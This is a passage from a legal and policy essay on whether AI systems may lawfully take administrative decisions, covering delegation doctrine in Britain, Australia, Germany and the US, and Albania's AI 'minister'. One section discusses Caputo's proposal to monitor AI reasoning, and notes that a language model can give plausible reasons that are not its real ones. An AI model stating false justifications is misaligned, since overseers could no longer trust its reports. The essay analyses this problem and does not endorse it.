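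Nearly all these experiments used American participants, and many had terrorists as the enemy, which could have inflated support. In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues addressed both problems with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the information about targeting risks and described the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Overall support was highest in China. Concern about mistakes therefore does not seem limited to Americans, although the experiment covered only four countries and the participants did not live near the imagined target.

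### Delegating a real choice

People may behave differently from how they answer surveys. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 participants, many of whom faced a choice between two real donations. They could let $5 go to a charity that would give one child a mosquito net, or switch to a $7 donation that would provide seven children with vitamin A. Both charities save lives, and neither choice was clearly right. The researchers paid out the chosen donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant.

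In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with samples chosen to resemble the German and American populations, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the person. Large majorities in both experiments kept the decision, whoever the delegate was, so the results conflict less than they seem to with other researchers' finding that people dislike machines making moral decisions. The human delegate was also a stranger with no special expertise, and a doctor or a charity expert might have attracted more people than the AI did.

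The second experiment also told half the participants that their choice was only hypothetical.

| Delegate | Hypothetical choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% delegated | 29.7% delegated |
| Another participant | 20.7% delegated | 15.9% delegated |
| Difference | 5.3 points | 13.8 points |

A study that used only hypothetical choices would have found less than half of the difference found with real ones. Hüholt and Szech think people wanted to avoid responsibility and found this easier to justify with an AI. People who delegated to an AI also reported a larger drop in responsibility than those who delegated to a person. In the real version, people who kept the decision had 20 seconds to make it, while those in the hypothetical version had nothing more to decide. A wish to avoid the countdown can't easily explain the results, because it should also have increased delegation to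 people.

Participants offered an AI delegate rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the choice was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those offered a human delegate rated it at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people talked themselves into a better opinion of AI so that they could delegate with a clear conscience. Another explanation is that people took the question more seriously when an AI might really decide. The difference was small, and even the higher rating was below the neutral point.

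The reasons students gave in the first experiment support the idea of self-justification, but the number of students was small. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 30 said it would decide better. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, only one said the person would decide better, and 12 admitted wanting to hand over responsibility. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained to imitate the people who had made the decision themselves.

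The participants were in the position of an official with a difficult case, and the children whose health was at stake had no say. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider in which the people affected by a fictional layoff decision favoured a human decision-maker. They also cite research in which people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but did not want to ride in one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that officials may be tempted to delegate hard decisions than that claimants will welcome the delegation.

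The evidence is mixed on whether officials can also shift blame to a machine. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 study in which people punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine. In two American survey experiments, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy did not find the expected shifts in blame when judges received advice from an algorithm, whether the judges followed or rejected it. A judge who takes advice still makes the decision, which may explain the difference.

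### Why the answers change

Most people have never had to think about how an AI system would decide their benefit claim, so they have to imagine much of what a survey asks about. For example, a claimant might lose £50 for each week of waiting and £1,000 if the office wrongly refuses her claim. An official takes five weeks and gets 5% of claims wrong, so her expected loss is £300. An AI system takes one week and gets 10% wrong, so her expected loss is £150. The table adds a third option, an office with enough staff to be as fast as the AI, and a case in which a wrong refusal costs ten times as much because she cannot appeal.

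| Cost of a wrong refusal | Official, 5 weeks, 5% wrong | AI, 1 week, 10% wrong | Better-staffed office, 1 week, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £300 | £150 | £100 |
| £10,000 | £750 | £1,050 | £550 |

The claimant accepts the AI if the only alternative is the slow office and she can correct a mistake cheaply. With the same values, she rejects it if the government could hire more staff or if a mistake would ruin her. She might also dislike being judged by a machine, as the people who stayed with the piloted drone may have done. If she would give up £200 to avoid it, she prefers even the slow official in the first row.

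In the British experiment, support for AI may have depended on the type of decision. Among people who had read about human decision-makers, the published regression results imply that about 55% wanted more AI after reading about welfare, 45% after reading about tax and 32% after reading about bail. A wrong bail decision can put someone in jail, which would explain the low figure. But the descriptions also gave the human decision-makers different faults, delay for welfare and inconsistency for bail, and people may simply think computers are better at reducing delay than inconsistency.

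A survey that asks only whether AI should decide benefit claims does not specify the waiting time, the error rate, the chance of an appeal or the alternative to AI. Two claimants who want the same thing may then give opposite answers because one is thinking of an office that made her wait five weeks and the other of a caseworker who once caught a mistake in his file.

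## Can a machine lawfully exercise a power given to an official?

A claimant who would gladly accept a machine's decision within a week still needs that decision to be valid. The office may later withdraw an invalid grant, and an invalid refusal may leave her with nothing to appeal against. Public approval cannot give a machine the legal power to decide, but a legislature usually can, by authorising the machine's use in the statute. The difficult cases are when a statute gives a power to an official without mentioning machines, and when it mentions machines but the power requires judgement.

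### Officials who act as the minister

Common-law countries start from the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that a delegate may not delegate further. If Parliament gives a minister the power to requisition factories, it has chosen who should weigh the reasons for doing so, and the minister may not pass that job to a contractor. Courts treat the maxim as a presumption about what the legislature wanted, so a statute can permit subdelegation expressly or by implication.

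Applied strictly, the maxim would bring government to a halt, because ministers hold thousands of powers that they never use in person. The English Court of Appeal addressed this in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had signed a wartime order requisitioning a food company's factory, and the company objected that the responsible minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene held that the official's decision was, in law, the minister's own. He reasoned that ministers could not attend to everything themselves, and that the minister would have to answer to Parliament for the decision, including for leaving it to someone too junior. Strictly, no delegation takes place, because the law treats the official and the minister as one, though lawyers often call this an exception to the maxim.

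Officials must still exercise some powers personally. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that only the Secretary of State could exercise that power, and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

Both of Lord Greene's reasons fit software fairly well. No minister could review millions of benefit payments in person, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a program as well as for a clerk. But *Carltona* attributes one person's judgement to another. The company complained that the wrong person had considered its factory, not that nobody had. When a program refuses a claim without an official's involvement, there may be no judgement to attribute. Officials arguably exercised their judgement when they wrote the program's rules. That argument works for a rule that stops a payment when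 a form is overdue, but it is weak where a statute requires somebody to consider what is reasonable for the particular claimant.

Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make benefit decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. The *Carltona* doctrine already allowed officers to make such decisions on the Secretary of State's behalf. The separate mention of computers suggests that the drafters doubted whether the doctrine extended to them, although they may only have wanted to prevent a dispute.

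### A letter that its sender never read

The argument arose in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. The statute gave that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. An officer in Hobart had authority to use it in the deputy's name.

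In December 2014 this officer keyed details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated and sent a letter that he had not read. In it, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him the money, and he paid on time. The tax office later told Pintarich that he still owed interest, and eventually waived only a very small part of it.

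All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter offered to settle the whole debt. But two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. In their view, such a decision needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expressed it. The officer had agreed to a payment date but had not made up his mind about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive it. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise very often.

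Justice Kerr dissented. In his view, a decision-maker cannot disown an official letter because it differs from what he had in mind. If the officer had dictated a letter, received a faulty version and signed it unread, the office could not have disowned that either. Kerr suspected that the usual picture of a person thinking first and then acting was becoming "an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision.

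The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A comment published by the Tax Institute (2018) described the question of whether a decision existed as intellectually engaging but of no practical help in running a modern tax system. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, used the case to ask whether traditional doctrines still suit digital administration.

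In *Pintarich*, a person held the file and the software produced a letter that misstated what he had in mind, so the case did not involve a machine exercising the power by itself. The majority also accepted that their general account of a decision might not fit every legal issue. But a fully automated refusal has no mental process behind it, so on their test it looks even less like a decision than the letter in *Pintarich* did.

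The majority's test also favours the agency, because the evidence about what its officers were thinking comes mostly from those officers. If a program waives interest by mistake, the agency can show that nobody had reached a conclusion, and collect the interest. If the program wrongly refuses a waiver, the taxpayer may win only a ruling that nobody has made a decision yet, and then have to wait for one.

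Kerr's approach also has a drawback, since one bad line in a template could waive a great deal of interest. An agency could still argue that such a decision was legally invalid, though the Deputy Commissioner chose not to in this case. It seems fairer to put the risk on the office than on a taxpayer who relies on its letter, because the office can test its own templates.

### Writing the machine into the statute

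German legislators avoided the question of mental processes. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act (a binding ruling in an individual case) entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it. The authority must also have neither discretion about what to do nor a margin of assessment, which is room to apply a vague standard without full court review.

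A decision to grant a parking permit to anyone registered in the zone could meet the second condition. A decision on Pintarich's request could not, because the Australian Commissioner may waive interest where it would be "fair and reasonable" or "otherwise appropriate". Separate German statutes on tax assessments and welfare, which account for a large share of all official decisions, let an authority automate fully unless something about the case gives a reason for an official to handle it. These statutes do not repeat section 35a's express exclusion of discretion, and they work only if a person or program notices the unusual case. European data protection law also gives people rights against some automated decisions.

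Australian drafters generally use a deeming clause, which legally makes a program's output the decision of a named office-holder. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example, under which a program's decision stands as the agency's own. By 2024, Australia had 46 provisions that let computers make administrative decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026).

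The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that want legislation drafted, calls for express statutory authority whenever a system itself makes a decision under an act. Under the note, drafters should then name a responsible person by position, usually the minister or agency head, and provide that the decision is "taken to be made" by that person.

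A deeming clause fixes the problem that *Pintarich* exposed. Nobody has to prove that the agency head thought about the claim, and the claimant knows whose decision to challenge. But the clause makes the agency head responsible without requiring them to judge the case, and they may first hear of it when the appeal arrives.

This hardly matters when the program applies a fixed rule, but it matters a good deal when the decision involves discretion, because administrative law forbids officials to fetter a discretion by tying it to a fixed policy and refusing to consider the merits of the case. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns departments that Senate committees will look for this risk. Its examples of decisions that require judgement include whether somebody is a "fit and proper person" or has made "reasonable efforts".

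In 2026 the Australian government went further, in a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. As introduced, the bill would let the scheme's chief executive use programs even for actions that require exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues, at the University of Technology Sydney, knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. Eight years earlier, two judges had ruled that there was no decision where no person had reached a conclusion, a step the bill would let a program take.

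Brennan and colleagues recommended banning the automation of discretion except where the result clearly benefits the person affected. Under their rule, a program could have waived Pintarich's interest but could not have refused to. In practice, it would approve the easy cases and leave the others to an official. This makes sense for applicants, but the treasury would lose money through the program's mistakes, and few people would complain about them.

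The government described the power more modestly, as a way to handle administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. In July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). A week is hardly long enough to get a new system changed. Parliament has since passed the bill, as the department announced in *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*. Some of its provisions had not yet taken effect at the beginning of October.

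Australia has no general statute on automated decisions, although the Robodebt royal commission recommended a common legal framework in 2023. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would create one. According to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was consulting on its own safeguards.

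The table applies each approach to two overnight refusals. In one, a program stops a payment because a form is overdue. In the other, it declines to waive a debt because a waiver would not be "fair and reasonable".

| Approach | Overdue form | Waiver not "fair and reasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich* majority, where no statute mentions automation | Probably no decision, because nobody reached a conclusion | Probably no decision, for the same reason |
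| Kerr's dissent, where no statute mentions automation | A decision, if it follows normal practice and looks like one | A decision, but a court might set it aside because nobody weighed the case |
| Section 35a | Valid if another provision permits automation | Not allowed |
| Deeming clause | The named office-holder's decision | The named office-holder's decision, if the clause extends to discretion |

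### Who may hold public power in the United States

American law has no general counterpart to section 35a. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026), in *United States*, found no federal statute that defines automated administrative decisions or sets out a legal basis for using AI in public administration, although a federal inventory listed 2,133 uses of AI at 41 agencies. Lawyers therefore have to rely on older doctrines about delegation.

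The nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress may hand its lawmaking power to others. Congress may let an agency fill in the details if it supplies an "intelligible principle" by making clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only in 1935. Since then it has upheld very broad grants of power, including one to set "fair and equitable" prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). An agency's later use of software does not affect whether the grant is valid, because Congress delegates the power to the agency.

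Courts are stricter about private delegates. *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a statute that let the largest coal producers and the mine workers negotiate wages and hours that bound smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because businesses were regulating their own competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Private parties may therefore help to govern if they work under an agency with real authority over them. A separate rule reserves some "inherently governmental" tasks for government employees.

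An agency may also want to pass on a power that Congress has given it. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington presumed that an agency may subdelegate to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders, unless Congress has indicated otherwise. The court ruled against the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, because it had left some decisions about access to their networks to state regulators. The FCC could have asked the states for facts or advice, but the court warned that an agency does not make an outsider's decision its own by rubber-stamping it.

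The Supreme Court was more tolerant of rubber-stamping in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that helps make service available at reasonable rates. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's expenses and the carriers' revenues, and the FCC uses the estimates to calculate what each carrier owes. The challengers argued that the FCC approved whatever the company sent. The Court found it enough that the recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The FCC also appoints the company's board, approves its budget and may revise its projections. The 2004 and 2025 rulings can be reconciled, since the earlier court asked whether Congress had allowed outsiders to decide, and the Supreme Court asked what the Constitution permits when Congress has allowed private help.

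Software does not fit neatly into these categories. A program that an agency builds and runs resembles a tool or a subordinate, so the presumption in favour of delegation to subordinates might cover it. A program that a company trains, hosts and updates involves an outsider in the decision. If such a program only makes recommendations, *Consumers' Research* suggests that an official's approval is enough, however quickly the official gives it.

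If the program acts alone, the closest guide may be a dispute about horse racing. Under a federal statute, a private authority enforces doping and safety rules in thoroughbred racing, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The authority can investigate and impose fines without the FTC's prior approval, and its penalties take effect at once unless an administrative judge or the FTC suspends them. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC's "tail-end" review came too late to make the authority subordinate to it. The Sixth Circuit found the FTC's oversight sufficient, at least to defeat a challenge to the statute as a whole. By September 2026 parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to step in.

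An automated suspension of benefits resembles those penalties, because the money stops first and a person reviews the case later, if at all. If courts ever treat a supplier's program as a private delegate, the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would count heavily against such a suspension. An agency could reduce the risk by owning the rules, having the power to change them, and requiring an employee to approve each suspension before it takes effect, although waiting for approval would give up much of the speed the agency was paying for.

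### Turning "fair" into numbers

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing doctrine allows government to make broad use of machine learning. Coglianese summarised the case in an essay for The Regulatory Review, adapted from a 2019 speech. He argued that officials already rely lawfully on machines such as thermometers and emissions monitors, and that algorithms lack the self-interest that led the Court to object to private delegates in *Carter Coal*. He added that the mathematics of machine learning requires officials to program a clear objective, which he thought would "surely satisfy" anyone's understanding of the intelligible principle test.

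An algorithm's supplier may have business interests, even though Coglianese is right that the algorithm itself has none. A company that earns a share of every overpayment its program recovers has a stake in the outcome, similar to the one that worried the Court in 1936.

A hypothetical example can test the claim about objectives. A statute requires an agency to divide a $600 hardship fund "fairly", and three applicants are short by $200, $400 and $600. A programmer could give "fairly" at least four meanings.

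| Objective | Ana, short of $200 | Ben, short of $400 | Cara, short of $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone the same amount | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Cover the same share of each shortfall | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Leave everyone with the same shortfall | $0 | $200 | $400 |
| Bring as many people as possible out of hardship | $200 | $400 | $0 |

Cara receives between $0 and $400, depending on the objective. All four objectives are clear, but the word "fair" does not determine which one to use.

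The intelligible principle test applies to the guidance Congress gave the agency. "Fairly" would probably pass, as "fair and equitable" did. If it failed, the program's formula could not save the statute, because the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that an agency cannot cure an unlimited delegation by adopting limits of its own. A clear objective therefore matters only to the agency's delegation to the program, where it is good evidence that the program is not making policy, although whoever chose the formula did.

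If the head of the agency chose the formula after hearing the arguments for all four, the delegation looks ordinary, because the program only does the arithmetic. If a contractor's engineer chose it because it was the easiest to compute, an outsider has settled a question that Congress left to the agency. The official who later approves the payments may not know there was a choice. *Consumers' Research* would offer limited support for this second arrangement, because the FCC knew which projections it was approving.

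The argument from mathematics has also become weaker since 2019, because an official can now ask a language model to divide the fund fairly and never choose a formula. The model will produce three amounts, and it may apply a different meaning of "fair" to the next three applicants. Its developers trained it on mathematical objectives, such as predicting text, but these are not the statute's objective. To rely on Coglianese and Lehr's argument, an agency would first have to choose a formula and then check that the model follows it.

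Coglianese argues that agencies required to give reasons for their decisions can explain what an algorithm forecasts and how they built and tested it. With any formula in the table, Cara could also learn from that explanation why she received what she did, but with a forecast from thousands of variables, she might learn only that the program is usually accurate. His argument about due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, has the same limit. The Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) balances accuracy, the private interests at stake and the burden on government, and Coglianese expects algorithms to do well on accuracy and cost. But an accurate system can still be wrong about Cara, and she will struggle to show the error if she cannot find out which fact counted against her.

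### Administrative law as a set of design rules

Caputo also draws on administrative law, but his question is when AI systems should help govern AI itself. He looks there for rules that would make such delegation safe, because legislatures and courts have long faced the principal-agent problem with expert agencies.

Caputo takes from the nondelegation doctrine the idea that a delegation should have a specific purpose, clear limits and a guiding principle. The Supreme Court requires Congress to be very explicit when it delegates "major questions" of great significance, and Caputo suggests that some subjects might not be delegable to AI at all. His candidates are critical thresholds for the risks of AI systems and the use of autonomous AI in the military, which people should design themselves or instruct and oversee closely. Yet he would let an AI system research and propose a threshold, which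 an accountable person would then accept or reject. This resembles the arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite*, with the AI in place of the coal producers.

Courts also have a way to review decisions they do not fully understand. A judge may not know whether an agency chose the right limit for a chemical, but can check whether it considered the evidence and explained its choice, which lawyers call hard-look review. The agency must give the reasons it actually acted on and may not invent better ones afterwards. Caputo would require the same of AI systems. He thinks that research into models' internal workings, together with monitoring of the reasoning they write out, could provide a stronger guarantee of this than human agencies offer.

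The demand for real reasons is hard to enforce against a language model, which could write a persuasive justification for any of the four divisions of the fund. A court can compare an agency's explanation with the memos and data that came before the decision. An agency could similarly check a model by rerunning cases with one fact changed. If the model's stated reason for paying Cara nothing is her savings, but it still pays her nothing when the savings are gone, that reason was probably not the real one. Such tests are better at exposing false explanations than at confirming true ones.

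Caputo also wants public participation. When American agencies make rules, they usually have to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. He would require AI systems that make governance decisions to address what people tell them. In the hardship example, applicants could argue about the four formulas before the agency adopted one, and some might suggest a fifth. Australia's seven-day notice for NDIS automation informs people but does not require anyone to respond to them.

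When an American court finds an agency's reasoning inadequate, it usually sends the case back to the agency. An agency that no longer had the staff to reconsider the case could only run the same program again and give the same answer, perhaps with a better explanation.

Caputo presents his framework as preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems of AI governance. The law is also changing, so anyone who adapts American rules for AI will have to decide which period's rules to use. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes, and Caputo reads that ruling as a judgement that agencies had too much autonomy.

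### An AI minister in Albania

Albania has gone furthest in giving a machine an official's title. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as the minister for public procurement and said that it would gradually take over decisions on tenders. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the National Agency for Information Society had created Diella as a chatbot, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, before the government gave it ministerial rank.

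Diella's title gave it none of a minister's legal powers. The president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for Diella's creation and operation. Under Albania's constitution, only somebody eligible to sit in parliament can become a minister, which rules out a program. In *Carltona*, an official acted for a minister who had the power and would answer for its use, whereas Diella has no legal capacity to hold a power and Rama answers for it.

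If Diella ranked the bids for a road contract, the validity of the award would depend on which body may legally award the contract, whether that body may automate the choice, and whose decision a losing bidder can challenge. Diella's ministerial title would not affect any of this or replace a deeming clause, which could make the ranking legally effective even if the program were not called a minister.

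Rama argued that Diella would keep corruption out of procurement. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that, a year after the appointment, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging. The allegations do not show that Diella ranked any bid dishonestly, but they weaken the argument that a delegate without self-interest is safe, since the people who write its criteria can still take bribes.

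Rama was still promoting Diella in September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. In that speech he called it an "instrument" of artificial intelligence, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). "Instrument" is closer to Diella's legal position than "minister", because an official or public body with the power to award a contract must still award it, even when Diella helps.

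## Which functions are reserved for government, and which for human beings?

US federal agencies may not pay a contractor to do "inherently governmental" work. A 1998 statute defines this as work "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Congress wrote the statute with companies in mind, not software, but the rule identifies task by task what a government must keep for itself, and some lawyers now treat it as a model for limits on automation.

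### Two tests and a list

In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, issued a policy letter telling agencies how to apply the definition of an inherently governmental function. The definition covers discretion in applying federal authority and value judgements made on the government's behalf, including judgements about money and entitlements. It includes, for example, decisions that significantly affect a private person's life, liberty or property. It normally excludes giving officials information or advice, as well as routine internal work such as running a cafeteria.

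A function is inherently governmental if it meets either of two tests. One is whether the act by its nature exercises sovereign power. Arresting somebody, sentencing them to prison and representing the United States in an international body all meet this test, however little choice they involve.

The other test concerns discretion. A task is reserved for government if whoever does it commits the government to one of several courses of action, unless existing guidance sets a range of acceptable decisions and officials supervise the work and approve it where necessary. A contractor may therefore sell surplus government trucks within a price range the agency has set, but may not decide which trucks to sell.

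OFPP also listed work that is "closely associated" with these functions, which contractors may do under closer supervision.

| Function | Federal employees must | A contractor may |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Decide that a price is reasonable and award the contract | Write the technical evaluation of the bids |
| Regulation | Determine what a regulation requires | Draft documents and analyse the options |
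| Hiring | Interview and select candidates | Screen CVs under the agency's guidelines |
| Criminal justice | Sentence a person to prison | Detain or transport prisoners |

A contractor who only makes recommendations can still perform a function reserved for government if the contractor's work is so extensive, or so close to the finished product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. OFPP told agencies to consider whether time pressure would weaken an official's power of final approval. An official who approved one of a contractor's recommended refusals every fifteen seconds would have trouble meeting this standard.

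### Why agencies struggle with the line

For years, agencies had to work with several competing definitions of "inherently governmental function," and in 2008 Congress asked for a "single consistent definition." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) kept the 1998 wording and added the two tests. Some people who commented on OFPP's draft objected that they could not tell certain "closely associated" tasks from inherently governmental ones.

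Most government jobs also mix reserved and open tasks, as the table shows. An agency has to break a job into tasks before it can classify them, and whoever divides the job can influence the classification. The discretion test adds to the problem because an agency can move a task from reserved to open by writing guidance and assigning supervisors, without changing the task itself. Guidance is easy to write, but supervision takes trained staff, and an agency may have hired the contractor because it had too few.

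People outside the government can do little about a misclassified function. OFPP's letter creates no right enforceable in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that even if a court declared a function inherently governmental on constitutional grounds, that would not necessarily mean the executive branch had lost the power to contract it out.

The rule also has a gap for software. OFPP's letter concerns the government's dealings with contractors, so it does not restrict a program that an agency's own staff write and run. Read literally, though, the statute would bar any program from performing an inherently governmental function, because a program is not a federal employee.

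### Rookard's proposal

In *Inherently Human Functions*, a 2026 law review article, Rookard proposes to fill this gap with a second category of functions, those that agencies may not hand to algorithms. Rookard wants Congress and the executive branch to establish the category formally. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman had already drawn the comparison with outsourcing in a 2021 book. As Sanchez-Graells recounts in *Can the robot procure for you?*, Chesterman argued that a human must take an active part in certain decisions and that the limits on outsourcing are a useful analogy for identifying them.

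Rookard argues that Congress and the executive developed the rule on inherently governmental functions because they feared that outsourcing would erode the government's independence, accountability and capacity, and that algorithms threaten all three in similar ways. Some scholars have suggested instead that the rule grew out of constitutional limits on giving public power to private parties, in which case it would have little bearing on a program that the government owns.

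OFPP's letter raises the same concerns, but they don't all apply equally well to software. OFPP calls for "informed, independent judgments made by government officials". An official who receives a finished recommendation, whether from a consultancy or a model, starts from someone else's conclusion. But a simple program the agency wrote itself may follow the agency's conclusions more faithfully than a clerk would, so independence is not always at risk. Accountability differs too, because federal employees are subject to conduct laws and ultimately answer to the President, while a contractor's staff answer mainly to their employer and a program cannot be held accountable at all. Outsourcing and automation are most alike in their effect on capacity, since both can leave an agency with nobody who can check the work.

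Rookard would define inherently human functions by the harm a decision can do, focusing on lasting harm to a person's well-being that is difficult to remedy. The groups most affected by automation would have a leading role in working out the details. This would help because officials can count the payments a program wrongly stopped, but claimants know how losing the money affected them. If a family lost its home because it couldn't pay the rent, receiving the missed payments three months later would not get the home back. The process could still miss people who would gain from automation, such as someone who has waited five weeks for a first payment and does not belong to any organised group.

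To enforce the category, Rookard proposes relying on inspectors general and agency ombuds offices, which handle complaints, and letting people sue if inappropriate automation directly harms them. Outsiders could then challenge agencies, which OFPP's letter rules out. According to Loyola University New Orleans' *Professor Rookard Focuses on Algorithmic Governance in Recent Law Review Articles* (2026), another Rookard article, due in 2027, warns against using AI to sort people into rigid categories that they cannot contest and that affect their access to healthcare or asylum. A wrong label could harm someone repeatedly if several agencies relied on it.

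### A parking fine, a child and a pardon

Reserving a task for government and reserving it for human beings can lead to different results. Cities issue most parking fines, and states and counties remove children from their families, so the federal outsourcing rule applies to those tasks only by analogy.

| Task | Must government employees do it? | Must a person do it, judging by lasting harm? |
|---|---|---|
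| Issuing a parking fine | Probably, although a contractor may collect a fixed fine | Usually not, because the city can refund it |
| Removing a child from a family | Yes | Yes |
| Granting a pardon | Yes | Not clearly, because a grant rarely harms an identifiable person |

OFPP generally treats collecting fines as inherently governmental, but makes an exception for fixed charges in places such as national parks. Imposing a fine is still an exercise of public power, even when a camera detects the violation and a price list sets the amount, leaving nothing to decide. A machine could do it without much risk of lasting harm. The risk grows if the fine goes unpaid and the city tows a car that somebody lives in. People who have been through this might tell a legislature to let machines issue tickets but require a person to decide whether to tow a car.

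Removing a child belongs on both lists, since returning the child a year later doesn't undo the separation. But leaving a child with a violent parent can do equally lasting harm. Grimon and Mills found fewer injuries among children whose caseworkers could see an algorithm's score, so banning algorithms at every stage could hurt children. A narrower rule would permit the score and leave the removal decision to a person.

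Even the narrower rule could do harm. If caseworkers made 50 grave errors in every 1,000 cases and a program made 30, reserving the decision for caseworkers would mean 20 more grave errors. The risk of lasting harm is a good reason to want the most accurate decision-maker available, which may not always be a person. Rookard's concerns about accountability and capacity provide part of the argument for still reserving the decision for a person, because somebody has to be able to reopen the case when new facts come up.

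The harm test fits pardons worst, because a pardon is a prerogative of the President. Even a harmless pardon would come from the wrong decision-maker if a program granted it. If harm were the only consideration, a program could grant any number of pardons, provided that a person made every refusal. A wrongful refusal keeps a prisoner in prison, and in a death penalty case nobody can put it right. A program that pardoned too freely would harm the public at large, but probably no individual with a claim to bring.

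### The giver, the recipient and the use

*The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Volokh, 2023) distinguishes three reasons why a delegation of public power may be unconstitutional. A giver-based limit bars the holder of a power from giving it away. For example, Congress may not hand over its power to make law. A recipient-based limit bars a particular recipient from exercising the power. The Appointments Clause, for example, requires proper appointment for anyone who holds significant federal authority. An application-based limit bars unjust use of the power, such as a ruling by a judge who has money at stake in the case.

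Each defect has a different remedy. The legislature can narrow the power, the government can choose or appoint a different recipient, or it can change the procedures and the pay. Volokh uses the distinction to argue that the Constitution contains no general ban on delegating to private parties. Many judges disagree, but the three categories are useful either way, and they also help in analyzing delegation to machines.

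Limits that depend on who is delegating the power apply to automated systems just as they apply to people. If the President may not give away the power to pardon, then neither a wise judge nor an accurate program may receive it. Congress likewise has to supply a guiding principle when it delegates a power, whoever uses it.

Limits based on who receives the power are stricter for programs than for people. The government can give a private citizen authority through a proper appointment, but Volokh points out that a corporation cannot be an officer of the United States. Presumably a program can't either, so an appointed person has to hold the power and use the program as a tool. People whose duties are not "continuing and permanent" are exempt from the appointment requirement, but a benefits program that runs every night for years would be unlikely to qualify.

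Application-based limits also remain, and they apply most widely. Due process binds states and cities as well as the federal government, so it covers parking fines and child removals, which the other two federal limits do not. A successful due process claim can also lead to damages. If a city pays the supplier of its parking cameras $5 for each ticket, the supplier has a financial stake in the outcome. A flat annual fee would remove that stake, which is the kind of fix Volokh has in mind.

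Rookard's proposal combines two of these categories. It would bar one type of recipient, machines, because of harm caused by how their decisions are used. If a city stopped towing cars over unpaid fines and refunded mistakes within a day, the harm would no longer be lasting, and the reason for the ban would disappear. The list of inherently human functions would therefore need regular revision, whereas the pardon power would remain non-transferable even if procedures improved.

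### When a company supplies the model

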